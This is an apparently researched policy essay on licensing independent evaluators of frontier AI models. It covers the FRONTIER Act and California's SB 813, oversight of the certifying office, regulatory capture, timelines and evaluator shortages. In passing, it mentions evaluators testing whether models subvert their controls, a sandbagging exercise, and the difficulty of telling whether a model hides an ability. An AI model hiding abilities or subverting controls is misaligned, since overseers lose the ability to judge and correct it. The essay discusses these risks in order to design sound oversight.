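Lawsuits can expose bad work that the office missed or chose to ignore, because injured people don't need an official's permission to sue. But lawsuits are slow and expensive. The women with PIP implants waited more than ten years for the Paris ruling, and courts in two countries took different views of the same certifier.

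The FRONTIER Act would remove most of this threat for licensed IVOs. The immunity in section 5(q) has only one exception, for death and serious physical injury. If hackers used an assessed model to do $3 billion of damage without hurting anyone, the property's owners could not sue the evaluator, even if it had deliberately lied. Prosecutors might still bring charges, because knowingly lying to a federal agency is generally a crime.

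Victims with physical injuries would also struggle. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, the evaluator must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowing it had no justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly probable, so recklessness isn't enough. The victim could not demand the evaluator's documents until the court had dealt with any motion to dismiss, and the government's copies of the reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The victim would therefore need good evidence of the evaluator's intentions before seeing its files.

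The immunity depends on whether the evaluator had a licence when it made the assessment, so an IVO that obtained its licence with a misleading plan could later lose the licence but keep the immunity for everything it had already assessed.

Small evaluators need some protection, but there are narrower ways to provide it. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours that apply only if the auditor followed established good practice, so careless evaluators would again risk liability. Germany caps the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence, but sets no cap for gross negligence or intent. An AI evaluator could buy insurance to cover a similar capped liability, and the insurer would have a reason to ask how carefully the evaluator works.

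## Who oversees the certifying office

A certifying office can license a weak evaluator, ignore a worrying report or go easy on a firm whose staff it knows well. Whoever supervises the office could make the same mistakes, and governments can't add checkers forever. Older industries have instead relied on reviews by similar bodies abroad, audits done for the legislature, lawsuits, published evidence and competing evaluators.

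### When a second check is worth having

An extra checker is useful only if it can catch errors that the first one missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office wrongly licenses one in five of the weak evaluators that apply. A reviewer who tests those licensed evaluators afresh, and errs just as often, would pass one in five of them, leaving 4% of the weak applicants with a licence. A reviewer who only reads the office's file also takes time and money, but might repeat its mistake nine times in ten, leaving 18% with a licence, only slightly below the original 20%.

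National accreditation bodies, which approve testing laboratories and certifiers, review one another. An EU law of 2008 requires each country's body to be evaluated regularly by its counterparts abroad. The reviewers inspect its offices and watch its assessors at work, and countries then accept one another's accreditations. Visits are better than a review of paperwork alone, but the reviewers mainly check whether the body follows the international standard for accreditation bodies. They don't retest the laboratories it has approved. They also know that the body they are reviewing may later review their own. The same problem weakened peer review among the big accounting firms before Enron.

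Foreign reviewers are more useful when they examine the certifiers themselves. After the scandal over PIP's breast implants, experts from the European Commission and other EU countries began joining national authorities on their inspections of notified bodies, the organizations allowed to certify medical devices. Within a few years, the number of these bodies fell from about 80 to fewer than 60. The joint inspections were only part of the reason, since tougher rules also drove some bodies out.

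Legislatures have their own auditors, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). These auditors can read an agency's files and question its staff, and they don't depend on the agency for money. They often discover things that nobody outside the agency knew, but they can only recommend changes.

Courts can force an office to change a decision, but they usually uncover little new information. A judge reviewing a licence normally works from the office's own record and asks whether the office followed the law and gave adequate reasons, not whether the evaluator is any good. Lawsuits also tend to push the office towards leniency, because a firm that fails to get a licence has a reason to sue, while few people are in a position to sue when the office licenses a bad evaluator.

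Publishing test results can remove the need for another layer of oversight if outsiders can repeat the tests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI with cars, which the US highway safety agency crashes into walls before sharing the results with the public. Anyone can buy the same car and repeat the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, introduced a test in which only a front corner of the car hits the barrier. Of the first 11 models tested, all luxury or near-luxury cars, only three were rated acceptable or better. The institute didn't need the government's permission to run the test, and others can check its results in the same way.

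Outsiders can retest a released AI model in much the same way, but they can't buy an unreleased one. The FRONTIER Act would also keep the evaluators' full reports from them. A certifying office could still publish its reasons for each licence, the scores on its seeded tests and the results of its back-checks. It could also release test models it no longer uses, so that researchers could judge whether the test was any good.

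For unreleased models, the best substitute is a second evaluator with its own access. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares the UK's AI Security Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. The difference may partly reflect what each was free to disclose. But if the labs had given access only to CAISI, readers of those documents would not have learned of the vulnerabilities the British institute found.

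### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

Aviation shows how a regulator can lose track of the people who do checks on its behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' engineers do part of its certification work. It once appointed these engineers itself and dealt with them directly. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the manufacturer chose and managed them, and the FAA supervised the manufacturer's unit as a whole. About 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who could act for the agency.

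The 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019 both began when a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down. During development, Boeing had roughly quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail, and key FAA certification engineers didn't know about the change. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had understood MCAS too poorly to judge independently whether Boeing's checks on it were adequate.

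In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee found that at least four of Boeing's authorised representatives, who act for the FAA, knew about this, but it found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure in their work.

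Better information would not have been enough. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash followed within five months. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. Hiring many more engineers might not change the decisions of an agency with this problem.

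In October 2015, 17 months before it approved the MAX, the FAA also received a warning from the Transportation Department's inspector general that it had no effective way to decide how many staff it needed to oversee companies with delegated powers, or to concentrate on the biggest risks. The inspector general had found a serious weakness but could not make the agency fix it in time.

Foreign regulators had mostly accepted the FAA's approval of the MAX without repeating the work, so their own approvals added little scrutiny. After the second crash, they judged the evidence for themselves. China grounded the aircraft first, and Britain and the EU followed a day later, while the FAA still saw no basis for grounding it. Canada then grounded it after satellite data showed similarities between the two crashed flights, and the United States followed within hours.

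Congress kept delegation when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA's acting head had testified that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. Under the act, the FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it and assign them advisers from its own staff. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs, and supervisors who interfere with the delegated employees face civil penalties. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical new design feature, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

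The reforms have only partly worked. An expert group created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganised unit still left room for retaliation through pay and layoffs. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off a MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had left out four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed Boeing, but it also faulted the FAA's oversight of the factory. The new rules on design approval had done little to improve that oversight.

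An evaluator licensed under the FRONTIER Act would at least not be the developer's employee. But if the certifying office only read evaluators' reports, it would know as little about the models as the FAA knew about MCAS. The office needs some staff who can test models themselves, and a head who will support them when a lab objects.

### An office created in a definition

The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license and supervise evaluators. The bill creates this post in a single line of its definitions, which specifies only that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the under secretary. The president nominates Commerce's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them, but the Senate would have no vote on this one. The definition also sets no term of office and requires no expertise.

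The bill authorises no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire. The Under Secretary could charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of handling their yearly registration statements. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce would have to consult the Under Secretary before suspending a model, but could then ignore the advice.

An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have put CAISI in charge of licensing and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. CAISI could also have collected fees from evaluators and large developers, and paid technical experts up to the vice president's salary. Its director would have reported to Congress each year on its budget, its goals and any staff shortages.

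That draft had its own problems. The section establishing CAISI would have expired after three years. Another clause would have barred governments from using information an evaluator or developer had given CAISI when regulating that organisation's related activities. Read literally, the clause would have stopped CAISI from disciplining an evaluator based on the evaluator's own reports.

Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers that CAISI develop respected methods for measuring AI models and that other officials handle licences and enforcement. This separation would make CAISI a better check on the certifying office, because it could test a model, compare its result with the licensed evaluator's and report a disagreement without having to admit that it had licensed the wrong firm. But the government has struggled to keep one set of experts, and this arrangement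 would require two.

Section 7 of the bill would have the GAO report to Congress each year on the supply of licensed evaluators, what keeps others out of the market, and how independent the evaluators are from the AI industry. The GAO would also recommend ways to protect that independence. The reports would give Congress a source of information that doesn't depend on the Under Secretary.

The GAO's report would cover the evaluators but not the office, so the GAO would not have to find out whether the Under Secretary had inspected any files, ordered any back-checks or refused any licences. Congress can request an audit of the office at any time, but a fixed duty would be safer, because legislators tend to lose interest in an office until something goes wrong. The GAO might also have little to describe in its first report, which would be due a year after the bill became law and only about six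 months after the deadline for the licensing rules.

### CAISI's money, staff and leaders

CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and has no power to license anyone. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is to be industry's main point of contact in government and make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators.

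CAISI's budget is small even for its present duties. The think tank IFP estimated what CAISI would need to do the AI readiness work that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigned to it.

| Budget | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Current appropriation | $10 million |
| Current total, including a loan from a federal technology fund | About $15 million |
| Ceiling in a House bill to put CAISI into law | $20 million |
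| White House request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for the full assignment | $84 million |
| Earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act | $100 million |

IFP's plan didn't include licensing evaluators, so its $84 million doesn't cover that work. The British institute's budget is already about that large. ABC News puts it at eight times CAISI's appropriation, and Transformer puts it at almost six times CAISI's total including the loan. Both comparisons imply $80 million to $90 million a year.

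The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing or contractors. Transformer reports that CAISI's small team is widely thought to include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but its best-known member, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, has since left.

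CAISI has also lost two directors this year. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April. Chris Fall took over that month and resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became CAISI's acting director, a Commerce spokesperson told CyberScoop. CAISI still had no permanent head in early November.

Both parties have some interest in strengthening CAISI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at a House hearing in January that it could use more resources, FedScoop (2026) reported. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Its $20 million would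 improve CAISI slightly but would not turn it into a regulator.

### The commission California dropped

The Assembly committee's staff analysis of SB 813 lists the seven members of the proposed standards commission: representatives of a large and a small AI business, an academic who studies AI safety, representatives of civil society and of workers, the head of the state accountancy board, and the attorney general. The governor would have chosen five of the seven. Encode, an AI policy group, objected that this gave one branch of government too much influence. The bill's author agreed to let the Assembly's speaker and a Senate committee appoint one member each.

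Seven people couldn't master every field that uses AI, as the California Chamber of Commerce said, but commissioners don't have to write every standard themselves, just as a judge can hear a patent case without being an engineer. The committee's staff suggested giving the commission more support from a state agency or having working groups draft standards for it to approve. A better criticism is that only one seat required experience in AI safety research, so most commissioners might not have noticed when their experts were wrong.

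The final law leaves these decisions to the Government Operations Agency, whose head the governor appoints, so Encode's objection now applies more strongly. Workers and civil society lost their guaranteed seats on a decision-making body, while engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency in working groups. These engineers know things nobody in state government does, and rivals may correct one another's mistakes. But their employers would all benefit from criteria that let lenient evaluators qualify. The agency should publish each group's advice and explain any changes it makes to that advice, so outsiders can see whose arguments it accepted.

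### Capture by the labs

A regulator is "captured" when it serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the usual outcome, because an industry cares far more about the rules it must follow than the public does. The theory fits AI well because a few very rich companies have a great deal at stake, and their regulators depend on them for information and may hope to work for them.

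Banking offers unusually good evidence on what makes regulators lenient. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used this rotation to compare their ratings of the same banks, and found that federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors. The study linked the states' leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to a lack of resources. It found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped to get jobs at the banks.

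This suggests that an AI office may need a proper budget and a narrow mission even more than strict rules on where its staff can work later. CAISI's place in the Commerce Department is therefore a drawback, because, as Transformer points out, the department exists mainly to promote economic growth. CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which may make it reluctant to embarrass American labs.

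Moving the office would not remove the pressure. The Department of Energy, one alternative lawmakers have discussed, has supercomputing agreements with AI companies. A more direct remedy would be to have two teams from different agencies take turns reviewing each evaluator. A persistent difference in their findings would show that one team was too soft or the other too harsh.

### Capture by politicians

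Political pressure on CAISI is easier to document. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns partly out of hostility to Anthropic, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about the reported ban that month, and Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained to the Commerce Department in August. NIST has since posted draft guidance on testing and items about new Chinese models, so the halt was not complete. But if the government can stop CAISI from publishing whenever it likes, it can also keep outsiders from checking CAISI's work.

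In November ABC News carried an Associated Press report in which two unnamed former officials said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

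The case for keeping the certifying office close to elected leaders has some merit. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government forced the company to withdraw them in June, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision. Elected leaders also have a legitimate say in how much risk the country accepts. They can have that say, and hear directly from CAISI's experts, without controlling which test results the public sees.

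Fixed terms traditionally protect regulators, but they have become less dependable in the United States because the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal. A legal duty to publish results by a set date would be harder to evade, since anyone could see a missed deadline. Congress could also have the evidence sent to people the president can't dismiss. The FRONTIER Act already does this in part by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive the evaluators' reports. They could not revoke an evaluator's licence, but they could sue a developer that broke the rules even if the Under Secretary chose not to act. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so the attorneys general would need secure systems for reading the reports.

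## How long certification takes compared with AI development

In March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of interactive puzzles that people can solve. By November, the best score on the test's standard setup was 79%. A certification office that opened in March could have spent those eight months approving its first evaluator, which would be quick for a public body. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the first report from a licensed evaluator could arrive 27 months after the bill became law.

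### How fast the models change

The March figure comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the November figure, for Claude Fable 5.2, comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, so the jump does not mean that the risk grew in proportion. The jump matters to a certifying office because applicants for a licence would have to list the benchmarks they plan to use, and in eight months this benchmark went from being too hard to distinguish between models to being fairly close to its ceiling.

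Evaluation methods also become outdated. As models do more without writing out their reasoning, an evaluator whose main skill is reading that reasoning becomes less useful, even if its skill hasn't declined.

Three labs released at least ten models in the first eleven months of 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google released Gemini 4. The true number is higher, because this count covers only the best-known models and leaves out those that the labs use only internally.

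The labs could also narrow the gap by slowing down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so that September, and paused training of its most capable models. Both companies still released new flagship models in November. They had presumably done much of that work before the pledges, so it is too early to tell whether the pace will change.

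### Five separate delays

Passing the law comes first. California's SB 813 took about 18 months to get from its March 2025 version to the governor's signature, and by then it had lost most of its contents. Congress has been slower. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Lau and colleagues report that Senate Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills.

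Officials then have to write the rules. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028, almost 16 months after the signing. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to propose the licensing rules, invite public comments and publish a final version. The same deadline would apply to minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, criteria for what counts as a significant change to a model, and two confidential reporting systems.

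That schedule is very ambitious for an office that doesn't exist yet. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reviewed 16 federal rules and found that they took about four years to complete on average, and that the quickest took about one year. An agency that misses a deadline set by Congress usually faces at most a lawsuit or tough questions at a hearing.

Standards cause a separate delay because lawmakers often leave the technical detail to outside bodies. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments, "taking into account relevant approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". If those are not detailed enough to use, the Under Secretary can issue vague requirements on time or take longer to write useful ones.

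Next, the office has to admit evaluators. The version of SB 813 on GovBuddy sets no deadline for the first designation, and the federal bill's licensing sections set none for deciding on an application. The UK Government says security products take six months to a year to be approved under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, which is a rough guide to how long a careful technical review can take. A serious entrance test would add to the wait. At the pace of the blue team in the sandbagging game, a 40-model test would take six people eight weeks.

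The evaluator's work can then take days or months. METR's investigation at OpenAI took six days on site, while Apollo's pilot there is to last four months.

Some of these steps can overlap. An office can build its test models while its lawyers draft the rules, and standards bodies can start before a law passes. But the Under Secretary could not issue a licence until the licensing rules existed, and no developer could hire a licensed evaluator until a licence had been issued. The legal steps must therefore happen in order, so a delay in one pushes back all the later ones.

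### The FRONTIER Act on a calendar

The table follows the July 2026 text of the bill and assumes that it becomes law on the first day of 2027.

| Step | Latest date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The bill becomes law | 1 January 2027 | Assumed |
| Licensing rules | 30 June 2027 | 180 days, section 3(c) |
| First licence for an evaluator with room for a client | 30 September 2027 | Assumed to take three months |
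| Large developers hire a compliance auditor, who needs no licence | 1 January 2028 | One year after enactment, section 4(c) |
| Very large developers hire a licensed evaluator | 30 September 2028 | One year after the first licence, section 5(b) |
| First adequacy report | End of March 2029 | Six months, section 5(f), counted from hiring |
| Public summary and redacted copy | End of April 2029 | 30 days after the report, section 5(j) |

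If labs kept releasing models at the 2026 rate, they would bring out about 25 more between the bill's enactment and that first report.

Both assumptions are optimistic. Congress has only weeks left to pass the bill, and three months for licensing leaves little time to test competence properly. If the rules came a year late and the first licence took nine months, the first report would not be due until the end of September 2030. The deadlines may also change. Representative Lori Trahan has announced a summary of an updated bill, with the full text still to come (Targeted News Service, 19 November).

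The delay could also be much shorter, because these dates are deadlines. A developer that hired an evaluator on the day of the first licence would get its first report by the end of March 2028, a year earlier. That year is the longest single item in the 27 months and is unrelated to how long testing takes. Congress would give developers this time partly because one evaluator can't serve all of them at once.

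Compliance audits would begin sooner, but perhaps not by as much as the table implies. The bill gives developers until 1 January 2028 both to publish the framework the auditor has to check and to hire the auditor. If a developer did both on the last day, the auditor would at first have almost no conduct under the framework to examine. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first substantial report would probably appear later in 2028.

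Unlike the federal proposal, California's law has passed, and its rules are due on that same New Year's Day. If the agency then took three months to designate its first IVO, the IVO's first annual report would come no earlier than April 2029, since the law doesn't allow one in the first 12 months. The federal timetable is similar, but it ends with a judgement on a lab's safeguards, while California's ends with an evaluator describing its own methods and funding.

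Voluntary access has been far quicker. METR had started work inside Anthropic by mid-October, the month after the company promised access. A lab can move that fast because it doesn't need anyone else's consent.

### The AI Act's missing standards

The European Union passed its AI law early but had trouble with the later steps. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply two years later. Companies were supposed to show they complied mainly by following technical standards. In 2023, the European Commission had asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce these by April 2025.

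The bodies missed that date and then a second one in autumn 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an "exceptional and temporary measure". If a draft did well in its public consultation, they would publish it without the usual formal vote and address any comments in the next version. This saves time, but they can publish a first edition with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

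By March 2026, the standards were expected at the end of the year at the earliest, according to *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* (2026) by DQS, a company that sells certification. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* gives April 2027 for several of them and reports that the Commission is drafting guidance to use if they are late again. The first standard to advance, on quality management, went to a formal vote, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives summer 2026 as its expected publication date. Others were still out for consultation in July. After publication, the Commission must still formally recognise each standard before companies can rely on it to show that they meet the law.

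Governments were also late in naming the national authorities that will enforce the Act, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

The EU therefore delayed its high-risk AI rules by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself*. Companies that put AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and vehicles have until August 2028. The delay gave unprepared companies more than a year of extra time, and companies that had spent money preparing for 2026 gained little from it. Both groups will probably take the next deadline less seriously.

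Smith, who writes about AI standards, predicted much of the delay and gives two main reasons for it. The committee needs consensus, and it is one of the largest and most diverse that European standards bodies have had in recent memory. The Commission also asked for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". A smaller committee might fix the first problem, but the second is worse for evaluators of frontier models because specialists still disagree about how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability.

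The comparison is limited because these standards are for companies that make AI products, not for evaluators, and the EU handled general-purpose models separately. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for those models in about ten months, with input from hundreds of organisations. It came out in July 2025, about ten weeks late. A voluntary code is easier to finish than a full set of technical standards, but the difference in speed is still large.

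### The queue for medical device certificates

The EU ran short of certifiers for medical devices. It adopted stricter rules in 2017, after the scandal over PIP's breast implants, and every certifier, or "notified body", had to qualify again before it could certify anything under them. The first qualified in January 2019. The new rules began to apply in May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic, and manufacturers could keep using certificates issued under the old rules until May 2024 at the latest.

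By late 2022 it was obvious that this would not work. The Commission's figures, from its January 2023 proposal to extend the deadlines, were:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Notified bodies qualified under the new rules | 36 |
| Applications they had received | 8,120 |
| Certificates they had issued | 1,990 |
| Certificates they would have issued by May 2024 at the same rate | About 7,000 |
| Old certificates that had expired or would expire by May 2024 | About 22,800 |

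The last two rows aren't perfectly comparable, since some manufacturers were going to withdraw old products anyway. But hospitals stood to lose working devices only because nobody had found time to review them. Manufacturers were partly to blame, since many applied late or sent incomplete files.

In March 2023 the EU let the old certificates run until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, provided that manufacturers applied for new ones by May 2024. This was probably the right decision given the alternative, but it means that some implants can stay on sale under the old certificates for more than ten years after the reform.

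The strict entry rules worked as intended by keeping out notified bodies that were not good enough. The mistake was setting an expiry date for old certificates without knowing how many new certifiers there would be. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by waiting for the first licensed evaluator, but a single notified body would not have cleared Europe's backlog of medical devices.

### How many evaluators the bill would need

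Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said it covers only "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If five of them count as very large, together they will need at least ten adequacy reports a year.

The number of people needed is harder to estimate. METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo has six at OpenAI, and Apollo's team is studying only whether models subvert the controls on them. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also covers weapons and cyberattacks, which require different specialists. A team of six for each area would total 18 people per developer.

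| Estimate | Very large developers | Evaluators for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: one team covers everything | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Middle: a team for each kind of risk | 5 | 18 | 90 |
| High: more developers and bigger teams | 8 | 30 | 240 |

Repeating a quarter of the work in one assessment out of five would add 5% to this, or four or five people in the middle case. Compliance audits also cover the smaller "large" developers. If there were 15 companies in all and each audit took four people three months, the audits would need another 15 people, though ordinary auditors could do much of that work. These additions bring the middle estimate to about 110 people.

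Brundage and colleagues think perhaps a few hundred people work in frontier evaluation. If the number is 300, meeting the middle estimate would take more than a third of them, and meeting the high one would take nearly all. Many of them won't be available, because they work for governments, hold shares in a lab or have only just left one. Particular fields also have shortages that the total doesn't show. Thirty biologists who can draw out a model's best performance, enough for five teams of six, may be much harder to find than 30 people who can test its hacking ability.

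Britain's wider AI assurance industry could supply some of the compliance auditors but would be less help in filling the other roles. Its firms have told the UK Government that they struggle to find people with the full range of skills, including machine learning, law and governance. The government has put £11 million into a fund for new assurance methods, with a first round planned for spring 2026. The middle estimate of 110 people would cost nearly $40 million a year at IFP's figure of $350,000 per technical employee.

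The bill's demands look achievable if the number of companies covered remains small and most of the specialists who could take part want to, though meeting them quickly would leave little margin. A new law would bring in money to attract recruits, but someone who starts learning the work when the bill passes may have only about two years' experience when the first report is due.

### What scarcity does to discipline

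If an office has three evaluators of equal size and removes one, the other two each have 50% more work. If it has ten, removing one gives each of the others only 11% more. The removed evaluator's staff could move to its competitors, but probably not in time for the next six-monthly report.

The FRONTIER Act would unintentionally make this worse. A very large developer must retain a licensed evaluator or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and section 5 makes no allowance for a developer whose evaluator loses its licence. Unless another evaluator had the capacity to take it on, the developer could be in breach through no fault of its own. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to defend their evaluators, especially lenient ones, and officials would know that revoking one licence could put two or three labs in breach. Prosecutors faced a similar problem with KPMG after Arthur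 Andersen collapsed.

Evaluators can work this out for themselves. In the earlier example, back-checking one assessment in five was enough to deter leniency. But if the penalty depends on the office revoking a licence, and it would do so only one time in four, it has to back-check four assessments in five to get the same effect. If it would revoke the licence less than one time in five, even back-checking every assessment would not be enough.

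A shortage of evaluators protects strict ones, since their clients have few others to turn to. But it doesn't make careless ones more careful, and an evaluator with too many clients may become careless without meaning to. It has to cut something to finish on time, and the long, tedious tests that catch rare misbehaviour are the easiest to cut.

Outsiders could see some signs of this. Evaluators would take on more clients without hiring and submit reports close to the deadline that describe fewer tests, and the office would record faults year after year without suspending anyone. The office could also start asking for more time, as the EU did with medical devices. An extension is sometimes unavoidable, but each one leaves the public relying for longer on whatever checks existed before.

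## Writing certification rules that can change quickly

Most current proposals for certifying AI evaluators borrow the idea of "regulatory markets". The government decides what result it wants and licenses competing private companies to work out how to achieve it. Gillian Hadfield, a law scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first posted the idea in December 2019, developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), and published the final version in 2026. King traces the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, to their work. Fathom turned a related proposal into model legislation and sponsored California's SB 813.

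### Fixed goals and changing methods

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out a design in which every AI company must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, but can choose which one and switch later. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and, if the government allows it, fines them. The government measures the results instead of approving each requirement, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients do badly.

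Certification rules should change faster if the law sets goals and private regulators choose the tests, because goals go out of date more slowly than methods. Suppose a law makes every developer run a named test for help with biological weapons, and models learn to recognise that test. Officials then have to amend the law or write a new regulation. If the law requires only that models give terrorists no significant help, a private regulator can replace the test the next week without a change in the law.

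Hadfield and Clark also expect competition to attract investment in better methods. A private regulator that finds a cheaper way to check models can win clients, which gives investors a reason to fund it. Engineers who leave the labs can start such companies using what they learned there. One regulator could hold licences from several countries, each with its own goals, so governments wouldn't have to agree on common rules first. An international effort to harmonise the rules for medical devices began in 1992 and failed after 20 years.

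The American laws use only parts of this design. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed evaluators choose their own methods but can't fine developers. SB 813 doesn't set a required result or make anyone buy an assessment, so California has approved sellers but little demand for their assessments.

### Objections to regulatory markets

The government has to be able to measure the result it wants. This is fairly easy for self-driving cars, one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, because the government could count the accidents among each regulator's clients. But AI catastrophes are so rare that a bad evaluator's clients could go years without one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a framework OpenAI proposed, pointing out that most of what the regime needs, including measurement methods and institutions to do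 the assessing, "has yet to be built".

Hadfield and Clark would begin with a general principle. For example, a company that tests models for biological risk would have to provide "high confidence" that a model doesn't significantly help non-state groups make certain toxins. A group of experts would decide what counts as high confidence, re-examine the licensed companies often at first, and add numerical measures as it learned more.

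This is a practical way to start, but it gives up much of the speed. An office can let evaluators change their methods whenever they like if it can measure results. Otherwise it has to judge the methods, so every important change needs a new decision from the same few experts.

An office could instead measure something simpler that is related to the danger. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Anyone with the questions can check this quickly. But a model could answer 25 of 500 forbidden questions and still pass, and the score doesn't show how much harm those 25 answers could do.

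Another objection is that private regulators would compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark reply that every licensed regulator must reach the government's goal, so they would compete on price and convenience instead. This holds only if the government notices when a regulator falls short, which again depends on measurement. Hadfield and Clark add that regulators would have a reason to expose competitors' cheating. That seems less likely in frontier AI, where confidentiality agreements stop evaluators from seeing each other's evidence. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings, and concede that their model cannot fix "a lack of political will".

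AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk loses money by getting it wrong. Insurers can also respond quickly, raising prices at the next renewal without waiting for a new law. But an insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit, so it has no financial stake in how much damage a disaster does beyond that.

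There may also be too few frontier developers to support a regulatory market. Hadfield and Clark imagine perhaps five or ten regulators overseeing about 1,000 companies, and they accept that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies built a given kind of AI. If the FRONTIER Act covered five very large developers and each evaluator needed at least two clients to survive, there would be room for only two evaluators. The idea suits hiring software, which thousands of companies use, better than frontier models.

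Unelected private companies would also be making rules. Hadfield and Clark think current practice is worse, because legislatures already leave the details to industry standards bodies, whereas in their model an elected government would at least choose the goals. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Andrew Freedman likewise argue that private governance cannot perform some functions of government.

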